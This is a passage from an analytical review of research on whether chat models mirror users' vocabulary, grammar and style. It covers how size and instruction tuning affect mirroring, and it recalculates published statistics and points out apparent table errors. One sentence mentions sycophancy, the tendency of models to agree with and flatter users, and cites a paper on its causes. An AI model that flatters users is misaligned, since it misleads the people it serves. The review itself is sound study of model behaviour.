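Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on 499 conversations with GPT-3.5, but only for the users' side. They obtained 0.034, almost the same as for GPT-4o, so users resembled GPT-3.5 about as much as they resembled GPT-4o. This result does not show whether GPT-3.5 mirrored users as strongly as GPT-4o did. The evidence for the older models' mirroring comes from Blevins.

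The other check tested whether the results depended on which strangers were randomly chosen, since each turn had only one. On the full sample, two versions of the user analysis with different random draws gave β₃ values of 0.002 and 0.004, and only the second was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the draw ten times. The users' upward trend was significant in all ten runs, with values from 0.0028 to 0.0047, and the model's trend was significant in none. The repeated draws didn't test the model's overall figure of 0.068, but a different draw is unlikely to change it much. That figure is based on about 13,000 replies, and the variation that the paper reports implies a standard error of roughly 0.004.

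### People on the telephone

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues used 500 conversations from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic such as child care or gun control. The callers' function words were 0.031 less similar to their own partner's than to a random stranger's, so at face value people diverge from their partners, while GPT-4o mirrors its partner.

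A larger effect in the GPT-4o conversations than in Switchboard would be weak evidence that chat models mirror users more than people do. Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls, and when one person tells a story while the other says "uh-huh" and "oh really", neighboring turns differ because the speakers have different roles. The average turn is 18 tokens long in Switchboard and over 300 in the GPT-4o conversations. Chen and colleagues recognize the problem, so they compare only the direction of the effects in the two collections and call for a baseline of people writing to each other.

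A different measure gives the opposite result on the same telephone calls. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, looked for grammar that passes from one speaker to the other over a whole conversation. They split each conversation in two and discarded a short section in the middle to exclude brief echoes of the last thing said. Then they checked whether grammatical rules from one speaker's second half had appeared in the other speaker's first half or, as a control, in the first half of an unrelated conversation. In 650 Switchboard calls, people were significantly more likely to use rules that their own partner had used earlier than rules from the unrelated conversation.

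The two results are compatible, because a caller can pick up a partner's sentence patterns over ten minutes while seldom matching the turn just before. But the human baseline is positive on one measure and negative on the other, so a claim that chat models mirror users "more than people do" needs to specify the measure.

### GPT-4o in conversation with itself

Kandra and colleagues wanted to run the same analysis on a language model. They judged logs such as WildChat unsuitable because each conversation has its own instructions, which makes comparison hard. So they wrote 17 descriptions of speaking styles and gave each to a separate copy of GPT-4o. One copy was told to be "hesitant and unsure", with fragmented sentences and trailing thoughts. Another was told to be poetic and full of images, and a third to speak without "fluff and filler". Every copy talked to every other copy about what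 makes a good day, which produced 136 conversations. The researchers did not instruct the model to adapt to its partner.

The researchers excluded twelve conversations that ended in repeating patterns. If the two copies of GPT-4o were echoing each other in those conversations, the estimate from the remaining 124 is too low to reflect how much the model adapts.

Their regression estimates how much more likely a rule is to appear in the partner's first half than in a stranger's, controlling for how common the rule is and how many different rules the speaker used. It counts only matches between speakers, so a copy repeating its own constructions doesn't raise the estimate. The coefficient for being in the same conversation was 0.198 for GPT-4o and 0.228 for the telephone calls. For a rule of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22% higher with GPT-4o's own partner than with a stranger,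 and about 26% higher in the calls.

GPT-4o's coefficient is slightly lower, but its standard error is 0.056, so the data can't distinguish the two. When Kandra and colleagues put back the very common and very rare rules they had excluded, the figures were 0.173 and 0.263, and the conclusion was much the same. They describe the model's adaptation as similar in extent to people's. This supports the claim that chat models mirror strongly, in grammar as well as vocabulary, but not the claim that they mirror more than people do.

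In a second experiment, two copies, one "smooth and reassuring" and one "analytical and precise", held 520 conversations on the same topic, of which 506 were usable. The researchers compared how often the two copies used each grammatical rule in each successive 200-word stretch. The frequencies converged throughout the conversations, fastest at the start.

This gradual convergence is compatible with the flat coordination scores in the ChatGPT logs, but it may not be adaptation. Both speakers were GPT-4o, so they may have become more alike because each drifted from its assigned voice back to the model's ordinary one. The first experiment controls for this by comparing partners with strangers, but the second reports no such comparison.

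When a model writes both sides of a conversation, the result can also be much more uniform than human conversation. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, in *Can large language models simulate spoken human conversations?* (2025), compared conversations written by language models with Switchboard calls and found "exaggerated alignment", which increased as the conversations went on. The models also often misused the small words that people use to coordinate a conversation, and their openings and closings were unlike those of real calls. The researchers acknowledge that some of this may reflect the difference between speech and chat. Another team, using the same human calls, found that models adapted about as much as people.

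### Why these studies can't identify the cause

If finished chat models mirror users this much, preference training might be the reason. Chen and colleagues seem to think so. In the introduction to their study, they write that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training, tend to validate what users say and mirror their style.

The data from the three studies can't show whether preference training increased mirroring, because every reply came from a model that had already finished all its training. To show that it did, a researcher would need mirroring scores for the same model before and after preference training.

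The researchers' own explanations for their results don't rely on preference training either. Kandra and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o adapts because everything it writes depends on the conversation so far, which it can retain word for word far better than a person can. Chen and colleagues also explain the model's behavior by the way it generates text from the preceding turns. Base models generate text this way too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) assigns preference training only a secondary role even in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users, though that paper is about opinions rather than style.

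The logs therefore don't show whether later training made ChatGPT mirror its users more or less. ChatGPT scored 0.068 on function words and the DailyDialog speakers scored 0.036, but nobody has measured the score of the base model behind ChatGPT. If the base model would have scored 0.100 in the same conversations, later training removed half of its excess over people, even though ChatGPT still mirrors almost twice as much as they do. If it would have scored 0.040, later training created nearly all of the excess.

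A chat model can mirror more than people do but less than its own base model does. Blevins and colleagues found cases of this among the open models. On the film scripts, judged by the share of new words, the base model in all eight pairs reused the most of its partner's vocabulary, the tuned version reused less, and the original screenwriter's line reused the least. Comparing only the tuned models with the scripts would correctly show that chat models over-converge, but it could lead someone to blame the tuning, which had reduced the convergence.

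The order is less regular for function words. In everyday dialogues, the three smaller Llama models and the smallest Gemma scored between their base versions and the original speakers, while the other four tuned models scored below the speakers. In the radio interviews, seven of the eight tuned models scored higher than their base versions, each by less than 0.01. Knowing whether a chat model mirrors more or less than people do therefore tells us little about whether its training raised or lowered its mirroring.

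## Does size change mirroring?

The evidence doesn't show that larger models mirror less. Blevins and colleagues claim this in their abstract, but their published function-word scores are mixed, supporting the claim for base models in everyday dialogues and contradicting it in radio interviews. There is better evidence that the smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, usually reuse more of their partner's words than larger models in the same family.

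### Twenty-four correlations

An appendix to the paper by Blevins and colleagues lists 24 correlations between a model's size and its mirroring score, one for each combination of four measures, three collections of dialogue and two kinds of model (base and tuned). A correlation of −1 would mean that the score falls in perfect step as size increases, and 0 would mean no trend.

All 24 are negative, ranging from −0.136 to −0.563, and the smallest p-value is 0.146. Chance would therefore produce even the strongest result about 15% of the time if size made no difference.

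All 24 correlations are negative, but this is weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be, because they all come from the same eight base models or the same eight tuned models. One large model that scores low for reasons unrelated to its size can pull down many correlations at once. Six of the correlations are for new words, where a lower score means more mirroring, so a negative correlation would mean that larger models mirror *more*. These six support the claim that larger models mirror less only if the researchers correlated the share of repeated words instead, which is what their printed formula gives.

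Each correlation covers only eight models, which makes a size effect very hard to detect. The usual test converts a correlation *r* over *n* models into

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With eight models, the correlation between size and mirroring has to be beyond ±0.71 to be significant at the 5% level (*t* beyond ±2.447). If the true correlation were −0.5, there would be only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The true correlation would have to be about −0.85 for an 80% chance, so the lack of significance is not evidence that size doesn't matter.

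Having thousands of replies per model makes each model's score more precise, so the data can show that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scores lower than the 1-billion-parameter Gemma. But the two models may differ in ways other than size, and only testing more models can show whether size explains the difference.

### The printed scores give different answers

The paper also gives every model's score, so anyone can recalculate the correlations. The last column below is calculated from those scores and does not appear in the paper. It shows the rank correlation, which measures how closely the models' order by size matches their order by score. The two 1-billion-parameter models count as tied in size.

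| Function-word scores | Published correlation | Rank correlation, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, base | −0.225 | −0.80 |
| Film scripts, base | −0.212 | +0.49 |
| NPR, base | −0.217 | +0.77 |
| DailyDialog, tuned | −0.233 | −0.63 |
| Film scripts, tuned | −0.256 | −0.07 |
| NPR, tuned | −0.218 | +0.04 |

The recalculated figures differ from the published ones and from each other. Two of them are significant on their own, and they have opposite signs. Larger base models match their partner's function words less in everyday dialogues (DailyDialog) and more in radio interviews (NPR). The four base Gemma models show this most clearly. From smallest to largest, their scores fall on DailyDialog (0.579, 0.575, 0.574 and 0.566) and rise on NPR (0.516, 0.521, 0.526 and 0.526, where the last increase is less than 0.001).

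These differences are also small. All eight base models fall within 0.014 of each other on DailyDialog, less than half the gap between a real human reply and a random line. A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so it can be strong even when the models hardly differ.

It's unclear what the published table correlates. The paper labels its figures ρ, a common symbol for rank correlation, but a rank correlation of these scores can't equal −0.225. Ranks move in steps, and the nearest possible values are −0.216 and −0.228. An ordinary correlation, which uses the parameter counts themselves, doesn't match either. It gives −0.59, +0.26 and +0.49 for the base models on the three collections. All but one of the published p-values fit correlations over eight models. The exception is for tuned models' length scores on DailyDialog, where the paper gives a p-value of 0.380 but a correlation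 of −0.221 should give about 0.60.

The strongest published correlation between model size and mirroring, −0.563, has the wrong sign if the printed scores are right. It relates the size of base models to how often they repeat proper nouns from the previous turn in NPR interviews. In the printed scores, the smallest Llama repeats them least (0.106) and the largest Llama most (0.145), and the rank correlation with size over all eight models is +0.59. The published correlation may be based on something other than the printed averages, but the paper doesn't explain what.

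The published figures are also oddly uniform. Twenty-one of the 24 lie between −0.19 and −0.28, although the four measures behave very differently elsewhere in the study. Until someone explains the table, it can't support the claim in the abstract.

### New words, and the smallest models

The share of new words best supports the claim. Recalculated in the same way, its rank correlation with model size is positive in all six cases, so larger models tend to repeat less of what their partner has just said. The correlations for base models are +0.55 on DailyDialog, +0.75 on the film scripts and +0.37 on NPR. For tuned models they are +0.80, +0.34 and +0.07, in the same order.

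Most of this trend comes from the 1-billion-parameter models. Two model families, each with base and tuned versions, were tested on three collections, which gives twelve sets of four models. In eleven of those sets, the 1-billion model's replies contain the smallest share of new words. Without the 1-billion models, the trend disappears, and the six correlations range from −0.49 to +0.54.

For the base Llama models on NPR, the share of new words does not change steadily with size. It rises from 0.452 at 1 billion parameters to 0.523 at 3 billion, then falls to 0.507 at 8 billion and 0.496 at 70 billion. Very small models may repeat their input because they are worse at predicting anything more specific, though no one has tested that explanation here. The measure also depends on reply length, so the smallest models' scores could partly reflect shorter replies.

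### Two apparent errors in the length scores

The length scores can't settle the question, because some of them are probably wrong. In the conference proceedings version, the NPR and film-script length scores are identical to five decimal places for all sixteen models, although the human and random baselines differ. NPR turns are on average more than four times as long as film turns, so the match can't be a coincidence. Someone most likely copied one column into the other table.

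The other apparent error is in the length scores for the largest Llama model, which are the same before and after tuning, at 0.65438 on DailyDialog and 0.59195 on the film scripts. The two versions clearly wrote different replies, since their other scores differ. On DailyDialog, for example, the function-word score falls from 0.571 to 0.528 after tuning.

If both errors stand, nobody can rely on the following results:

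- The NPR length scores, including the finding that models match length much more closely than people do in interviews. The paper explains that finding by the structure of interviews, but there may be nothing to explain.
- The overall finding that models out-mirrored people on length in 62.5% of cases. That is 30 of 48 combinations, and up to sixteen of the 30 could come from the NPR column.
- Any comparison of the largest Llama's length score before and after tuning.
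- Any size trend in length that depends on the largest model.

The last of these matters most for size. Among base models on DailyDialog, the rank correlation between size and length score is −0.72, which suggests that larger models mirror length less, but it weakens to −0.58 without the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The published correlations hint that the correct NPR scores exist. The film and NPR correlations for length differ slightly (−0.252 and −0.263 for base models), but they would be identical if the researchers had calculated them from the printed columns. The researchers have released their code and the models' replies, so it should be possible to recalculate the length scores. The errors don't affect the function-word, proper-noun or new-word columns, which show no such duplication.

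### Gemma and Llama behave differently

Pooling the two families hides a difference between them. The table shows the tuned models on DailyDialog. The grammar columns show odds ratios, calculated from the coefficients that Eberstadt reports for the same replies. They compare a model's odds of reusing one of its partner's grammatical rules with the odds for the person it replaced, so 1 means the odds are equal. The last column compares replies with the same number of distinct rules.

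| Tuned model | Function words | New words | Grammar reuse against people | The same, at equal reply size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 0.570 | 0.696 | 1.49 | 1.69 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.518 | 0.758 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.518 | 0.760 | 1.68 | 1.07 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.493 | 0.761 | 1.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 1B | 0.540 | 0.706 | 2.22 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3B | 0.546 | 0.725 | 1.77 | 1.22 |
| Llama 8B | 0.553 | 0.728 | 1.68 | 1.24 |
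| Llama 70B | 0.528 | 0.730 | 1.63 | 1.18 |

Gemma's mirroring score for function words falls by 0.077 from the smallest model to the largest, and two thirds of that drop comes between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Llama's score rises slightly up to 8 billion parameters and then falls, but it stays within a range of 0.025 across a seventyfold increase in size.

The contrast between Gemma and Llama also holds within the nine word classes. The largest tuned Gemma scores lower than the smallest on every class, with the biggest drops for quantifiers (0.143) and conjunctions (0.138). For Llama, seven classes fall and two rise, and no change exceeds 0.043. On the film scripts, the tuned Llama models' score rises from 0.501 at 1 billion parameters to 0.539 at 70 billion, while Gemma's falls from 0.557 to 0.465.

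The pattern is reversed for grammar. With each increase in model size, Gemma shares more of its partner's grammar and Llama shares less. When replies of equal size are compared, the Gemma trend disappears and only the 1-billion-parameter model stands out, with a high score. Larger Gemma models share more grammar with their partners because their replies contain more grammatical structures.

Four models per family are too few to test for a trend with size. Four models can be ranked by mirroring in 24 ways, and in two of these mirroring consistently rises or consistently falls with size. Chance would produce one of those two rankings 8% of the time, so even a perfect trend in one family wouldn't be significant at the 5% level.

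Models within a family also differ in more than size. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llamas come from release 3.2, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter ones from release 3.1. The researchers reduced the precision of the stored weights only for the 70-billion model, so that it would fit on their hardware. The dip in Llama's function-word score at 70 billion could come from size, from the reduced precision, or from neither.

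*Linguistic Accommodation in Corpora and Large Language Models*, a student poster from the University of Vienna, found a similar contrast. Innocenti, Gwizdek and Schmalwieser had four tuned models (Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama with 3 and 8 billion) replace one speaker in the same three collections. They compared styles using a program designed to judge whether two texts have the same author. The two Gemma models differed from each other, but the two Llamas behaved almost alike, so size did not consistently predict mirroring.

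This is minor evidence. The poster gives no scores and doesn't show which Gemma model mirrored more. It also isn't independent of the larger study, which Schmalwieser co-wrote and whose acknowledgments credit the other two students for early work on the subject.

### Priming in small and large models

Experiments on structural priming (the reuse of a sentence pattern just read) might settle the question if conversation studies can't, because researchers write the sentences themselves, which gives them much more control. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o can't replace these experiments because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either model.

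Earlier work mostly measured the probability models assign to a given sentence. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* examined whether models retain structure from the text just before, much as people briefly retain a pattern they have just heard. Jumelet and colleagues looked at this effect, called priming, in individual tokens and found that where it occurs in the sentence helps explain what strengthens it. Neither approach has the model write anything, so a stronger preference for a pattern may not show up in its replies.

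In *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026), models read a sentence such as "The woman gave the man the book" or "The woman gave the book to the man", and then completed an unrelated opening such as "The student sent the". The researchers counted how often the completion followed the pattern of the first sentence. They tested only base models, to keep the effects of instruction tuning out of the results. The seven models were small and large versions of Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), EuroLLM (1.7 and 9 billion) and Qwen3 (1.7 and 8 billion), and Phi-2 (2.7 billion).

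All seven models showed priming for both patterns. They used a pattern more often after reading it than after reading the alternative pattern, another kind of sentence, or nothing. So priming appears in written output both below 2 billion parameters and at 9 billion. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether it grows or shrinks between those sizes.

Their design wouldn't support a strong conclusion about size anyway. With three pairs of models, all three would show a difference in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. The researchers also relied on a trained classifier to sort the completions by pattern. They checked it by hand on only three of the smaller models, where it agreed with human annotators 86% to 90% of the time. If its error rate differs for the larger models, that could create or hide a size difference.

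Their results also depend on whether priming is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. Without priming, models write "gave the book to the man" more often than "gave the man the book". Priming added more percentage points to the common pattern, but the rarer pattern grew more relative to its starting rate. If a large and a small model use a pattern at different rates before priming, the effect could therefore look stronger in the large model on one scale and stronger in the small model on the other.

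### Copying that rises and falls with size

The best evidence that size can change how a model follows its context concerns single words. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies "contextual entrainment", a model's tendency to favor a word just because it appeared earlier. The researchers placed some text before an unfinished statement, such as "The capital of Germany is", and measured how much that text raised the model's raw score for continuing with a distracting word.

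The added text was of four kinds. It could be a false claim ("The capital of Germany is Munich."), a related truth ("The Eiffel Tower is in Paris."), an irrelevant truth ("The water is warm.") or a random word ("Calculator."). The researchers tested seven Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and fitted the size of the boost, *E*, to a power law in the number of parameters, *N*:

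E(N) = a × N^b

A negative exponent *b* means that larger models copy less, and a positive one means that they copy more. The exponent was −0.33 for false claims, −0.135 for related truths, +0.091 for irrelevant truths and +0.217 for random words, and all four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Each doubling in size therefore cut the boost from a false claim by about 20% and increased the boost from a random word by about 16%. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost from a false claim fell from 9.69 to 2.30, and the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The same split appeared in a second model family, Pythia.

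Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models get better both at picking up whatever patterns their context contains and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they have learned. In their account, rejection outweighs copying when the content is meaningful, but meaningless content gives the models nothing to reject, so they copy it. The researchers didn't look inside the models to check this.

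These results undermine the assumption that size must push mirroring in one direction, though they come from base models completing facts and don't measure style. A user's "lol" is neither true nor false, so it may be closer to the random word than to the false claim, in which case larger base models would copy it more. But "lol" comes in a coherent message, unlike "Calculator," so the results don't allow a confident prediction either way.

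The study also shows that a small number of models can be enough to show an effect. It used seven, one fewer than Blevins and colleagues had in each correlation, but all seven belong to one family and span more than a hundredfold range in size, and the effect follows a smooth curve.

### What would establish a size effect

A convincing study of mirroring could copy that design. It would take at least seven models from one family, all trained on the same text by the same method, and have each continue the same conversations. It would then repeat the test with a second family. A study of unrelated models would need about 29 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

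The study would need a directional measure, such as the coordination score, to separate a model's responsiveness to the user from its own habits, and it would need to control for reply length. Testing the base and tuned versions separately would show whether size itself affects mirroring or only changes how strongly tuning affects it, as the Gemma scores suggest it might.

The claim that larger models mirror less would have to hold in both families and in more than one kind of conversation, even with the smallest models excluded. On the function-word scores published so far, it does not hold in a second kind of conversation. On new words, it does not hold once the 1-billion-parameter models are excluded.

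## Does instruction tuning reduce adaptation or impose a style of its own?

Instruction tuning seems both to reduce adaptation and to impose a style of its own. A tuned model can score lower on mirroring because it adapts less to the user, or because it has acquired habits that it uses with everyone. The function-word scores that Blevins and colleagues published mostly point to new habits. So do studies of longer texts, in which tuned models drift towards a dense, formal style even when prompted to imitate another. The evidence on grammar suggests that tuned models also adapt less.

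### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a base model uses a conjunction such as "and" or "but" in 40% of its replies to messages that contain one, and in 20% of its replies to messages that don't. If tuning made the model less responsive, both figures might become 30%. If tuning gave it a wordier style but left its responsiveness unchanged, they might become 80% and 60%. The difference would still be 20 points, but the model would match users who rarely use conjunctions much worse than before, and users who use them constantly much better.

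Losing responsiveness can lower a model's style-matching score only to about the random baseline, which is what a model would score if it did not adapt to its user at all but otherwise wrote like the people in the collection. A model's habitual style can lower the score below that baseline if it is far enough from the user's style, or raise the score if the user happens to write the same way.

The two causes can also be linked, because a strong enough habit reduces responsiveness by itself. A model that already uses conjunctions in 95% of its replies can barely increase that rate when the user uses them.

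### Eight pairs in three collections

The table shows how much each model's function-word score changed with tuning, calculated from the published averages. A minus sign means the tuned version matched its partner less than the base version did.

| Model | DailyDialog | Film scripts | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | −0.039 | −0.082 | +0.005 |
| Llama 3B | −0.027 | −0.064 | +0.002 |
| Llama 8B | −0.024 | −0.041 | +0.005 |
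| Llama 70B | −0.043 | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Gemma 1B | −0.009 | −0.028 | +0.008 |
| Gemma 4B | −0.056 | −0.067 | +0.001 |
| Gemma 12B | −0.056 | −0.058 | +0.0003 |
| Gemma 27B | −0.073 | −0.129 | −0.007 |

The score falls in all eight pairs on both DailyDialog and the film scripts, by an average of 0.041 and 0.065 respectively. On NPR it rises in every pair except Gemma 27B, and the average change is +0.002. The rises on NPR are too small to count as more mirroring, but the absence of a fall still needs explaining. The base models scored between 0.516 and 0.533 there, well above the random baseline of 0.480, so if tuning simply made models less responsive, those scores should have dropped too.

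The scores below the random baseline are even harder to explain by lost responsiveness. Of the 48 combinations of model and collection, four fall below it, all with tuned models. They are Gemma 27B on DailyDialog (0.493 against 0.505) and Gemma 27B (0.465 against 0.523), Llama 1B and Gemma 4B on the film scripts. On the film scripts, Gemma 27B scores 0.058 below the random lines, while the screenwriters' own lines score only 0.009 above them. A model that simply ignored its partner would not score that far below random lines. Either Gemma 27B's own style differs from that of the scripts, or it is actively moving away from its partner's style, and nothing in the paper suggests the latter.

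### How leaving words out can look like mirroring

On DailyDialog, base models outscore people on quantifiers ("some", "many"), conjunctions and adverbs. Blevins and colleagues suspect that this is because the models use these words less. They checked this for quantifiers in the largest base Llama. Only 27% of the reference lines contain a quantifier. The model used fewer quantifiers than the original speaker in 28.6% of its replies to turns that contained one, and in 24.1% of its replies to turns that didn't. The two rates are similar, so the shortfall had little to do with whether the partner had just used a quantifier.

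This habit raises the score if two absences count as a match, as they do in the original style-matching formula. The researchers must have counted them that way, because the random baseline for quantifiers is 0.588. If 27% of turns contain a quantifier, two unrelated turns both contain one only about 7% of the time (0.27 × 0.27). The baseline could therefore not have exceeded 0.07 if two absences had scored zero, or 0.16 if the researchers had left those pairs out.

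A model that never used a quantifier would score 0.73 without adapting to its partner. In 100 exchanges, 73 of the partner's turns contain no quantifier, and the model would score 1 on each of those and 0 on the other 27. Its average would be higher than that of the people in DailyDialog, who scored 0.59, and the base models, which scored between 0.69 and 0.70.

Tuned Gemma does the opposite with conjunctions. In one exchange, a speaker points out the shelf with the over-the-counter medicine in a sentence with no conjunction. The base version of Gemma 27B replies "Thank you." and the tuned version replies "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" Because of the "And", the tuned model scores zero on conjunctions while the base model gets a perfect score, even though "Thank you" isn't a better imitation of the speaker's style.

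Blevins and colleagues conclude that tuned models match less on word classes such as conjunctions because they overuse them. People used a conjunction in 39% of their lines. Tuned Gemma 27B used more conjunctions than the original speaker in 47.0% of its replies, and more than its base version in 59.1%.

A rough calculation shows how far habits alone can go. Let *p* be the share of the partner's turns that contain a word class, *q* the share of the model's replies that contain it, and *m* the average match when both do. If the model pays no attention to its partner, its expected score is

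(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *p* × *q* × *m*

For random lines, *p* and *q* are about equal, so the random baseline gives an *m* of about 0.76 for quantifiers and 0.80 for conjunctions. Solving the formula for *q* then gives the share of replies that would produce each published score.

| Share of lines containing the class | People | Gemma 27B, base (estimated) | Gemma 27B, tuned (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
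| Quantifiers | 27% | 8% | 37% |
| Conjunctions | 39% | 22% | 68% |

The estimates assume that *m* is the same for models as for people, which may be wrong, but they agree well with the counts in the paper. At these rates, and without any adaptation to the partner, the tuned model would use a conjunction where the original speaker used none in about 42% of replies, and where the base model used none in about 53%. The published figures of 47.0% and 59.1% should be somewhat higher, because they also include replies where both used conjunctions and the tuned model used more.

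A base model that uses these two word classes too rarely and a tuned model that uses them too often can produce the published scores for those classes even if neither model adjusts to the other speaker. Some adjustment could still be hidden in the averages. The two classes account for 45% of Gemma 27B's fall on DailyDialog, and most of the rest comes from articles, impersonal pronouns and adverbs.

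### Why radio interviews are different

The same habits can explain why tuning doesn't lower the scores on NPR. Interview turns are much longer than DailyDialog turns, so they are more likely to contain common words such as "and" or "of". On NPR, a model loses points for leaving such words out.

On word-class measures, the tuned version scores lower than the base version for conjunctions in all eight pairs on DailyDialog, but higher in all eight on NPR. On NPR it also scores higher for prepositions in all eight pairs, by 0.064 on average. All eight base models score below the random baseline for both word classes on NPR, which shows that base models also have habits that can lower their scores.

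Other classes move the opposite way. In the NPR interviews, tuned models score lower than base models on quantifiers and adverbs in all eight pairs. The rises and falls nearly cancel, so the averages over the nine classes barely change, even though tuning changed these models' behavior about as consistently in interviews as in everyday dialogue.

Some of this may be due to reply length, which the experiment didn't control for. If tuned models "overuse" conjunctions mainly because they write longer replies, a shorter length limit would remove much of the effect.

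The habits also depend on the developer. On DailyDialog, the tuned Llama models match their partners about as well as people do on most word classes, while the tuned Gemma models fall short on several, including articles and impersonal pronouns. Both families are instruction-tuned, so the tuning data probably matters more than tuning itself.

### The style of tuned models in longer texts

Dialogue replies of 30 words are too short to show much of a style. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used longer passages in *Do LLMs write like humans?*. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which included academic writing, news, fiction, spoken word, blogs, and television and film scripts. They gave each model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage.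 The models were Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a tuned version, plus GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini. After the researchers removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained that every model had continued.

The researchers counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o, for example, wrote "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Tuned models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations as humans (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"). The base Llama models were much closer to the human rates.

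Classifiers trained on the 66 features confirm the difference. They typically told one model's texts from human ones with 93% to 98% accuracy. A simpler classifier, which adds up the features without considering how they combine, did about as well on the tuned models but reached only about 75% on the base Llamas. Classifiers trained on tuned models also recognized scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5 better than chance, while those trained on base models did not, so tuned models from different companies seem to share some features of style.

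Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning trains models in a noun-heavy, information-dense style and limits their ability to mimic others. The evidence is stronger for the trained-in style than for the limit on mimicry. A model could use twice as many nominalizations as people in every genre and still adapt, by using far more of them in an academic paper than in a film script. Reinhart is more cautious in Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it AI?*, saying that models "write a certain way" and "don't necessarily adapt".

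A base model's average can also look human when the model isn't following its prompts. Base Llama sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and one of its texts contains the name "Deborah" 308 times. One has to look at individual texts to know whether a model followed its prompt.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of British English texts from many genres and compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next. They placed every text on six scales that Biber derived from linguistic features that tend to occur together. One scale runs from involved language, such as conversation and personal letters, to informational language, such as reports, and another measures overt persuasion.

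The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters came closest to the human texts. On average, its continuations differed from the author's by about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did very well. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B failed completely on some texts. Those source texts were spread out, but their continuations clustered at about −30 on the first scale and 7.5 on the persuasion scale. This is good evidence that the tuned model imposes a fixed style on some texts, but it followed others reasonably well.

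The chat version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from its text-completion version mainly in fiction, and hardly at all in news and academic writing. Tuning does not seem to add the same amount of formality to every kind of writing. However, OpenAI had already applied preference training to the completion version, so this isn't a true comparison of base and tuned models.

Milička and colleagues also found that instructions can impose a style without further training. When they replaced a short instruction with the long one that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, GPT-3.5's style shifted substantially and fairly evenly across genres. By this measure, GPT-3.5 with the long instruction resembled GPT-4 more than it resembled itself with the short one. So part of what users experience as a chat model's fixed style may come from its hidden instructions.

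Prompting is a weakness of the main comparison too. The base models received only the text to be continued, while the tuned models were also told to continue it in the same style for at least 5,000 words. The instruction was hard to avoid, because without it the tuned models tended to summarize the text or answer questions in it. But it may account for some of the difference between the base and tuned models.

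Neither study shows that all tuned models share one style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation* found common tendencies, but its companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), concludes that there is no single "AI language". *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes how little research there is on how tuning affects the variety of grammar in a model's output. Its own comparison sets older base models against newer tuned ones, so it can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the models being newer.

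### A study that finds no difference

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) seems to contradict all this. It covers 17 models and reports that base and tuned versions of the same model are statistically indistinguishable in style. Mahapatra concludes that tuning is not the cause of the "AI voice".

Of the 17 models, four are small ones that Mahapatra trained to test a remedy. The other 13 include only four pairs of base and tuned models, so the comparison is much smaller than it first appears. One pair isn't an exact match because it sets version 0.3 of the base Mistral model against version 0.2 of the tuned one.

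Each model wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 prompts, such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work. Mahapatra used pattern matching to count 24 features, including bullet points, headers, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature, he divided the model's rate by the rate in a large collection of human text, so a ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as people do. The table shows the average ratio across features.

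| Pair | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

In three of the four pairs, the tuned version is much further from human text. The differences aren't statistically significant, but the averages are so unstable that only an enormous and consistent difference could be. Headers alone, with a ratio of about 2,097, account for more than four fifths of tuned OLMo's average. That ratio is so large partly because headers are very rare in the human text used for OLMo. They are about 800 times as common in the collection used for the other models.

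Llama 8B, the exception, has a high base score mostly because its base version used "delve into" at 178 times the human rate, which accounts for about 60% of its average. Milička and colleagues warn that recent base models may have trained on text written by earlier chat models. If so, base Llama could have learned some of the chat style before any tuning, and comparing it with its tuned version would understate the effect of tuning.

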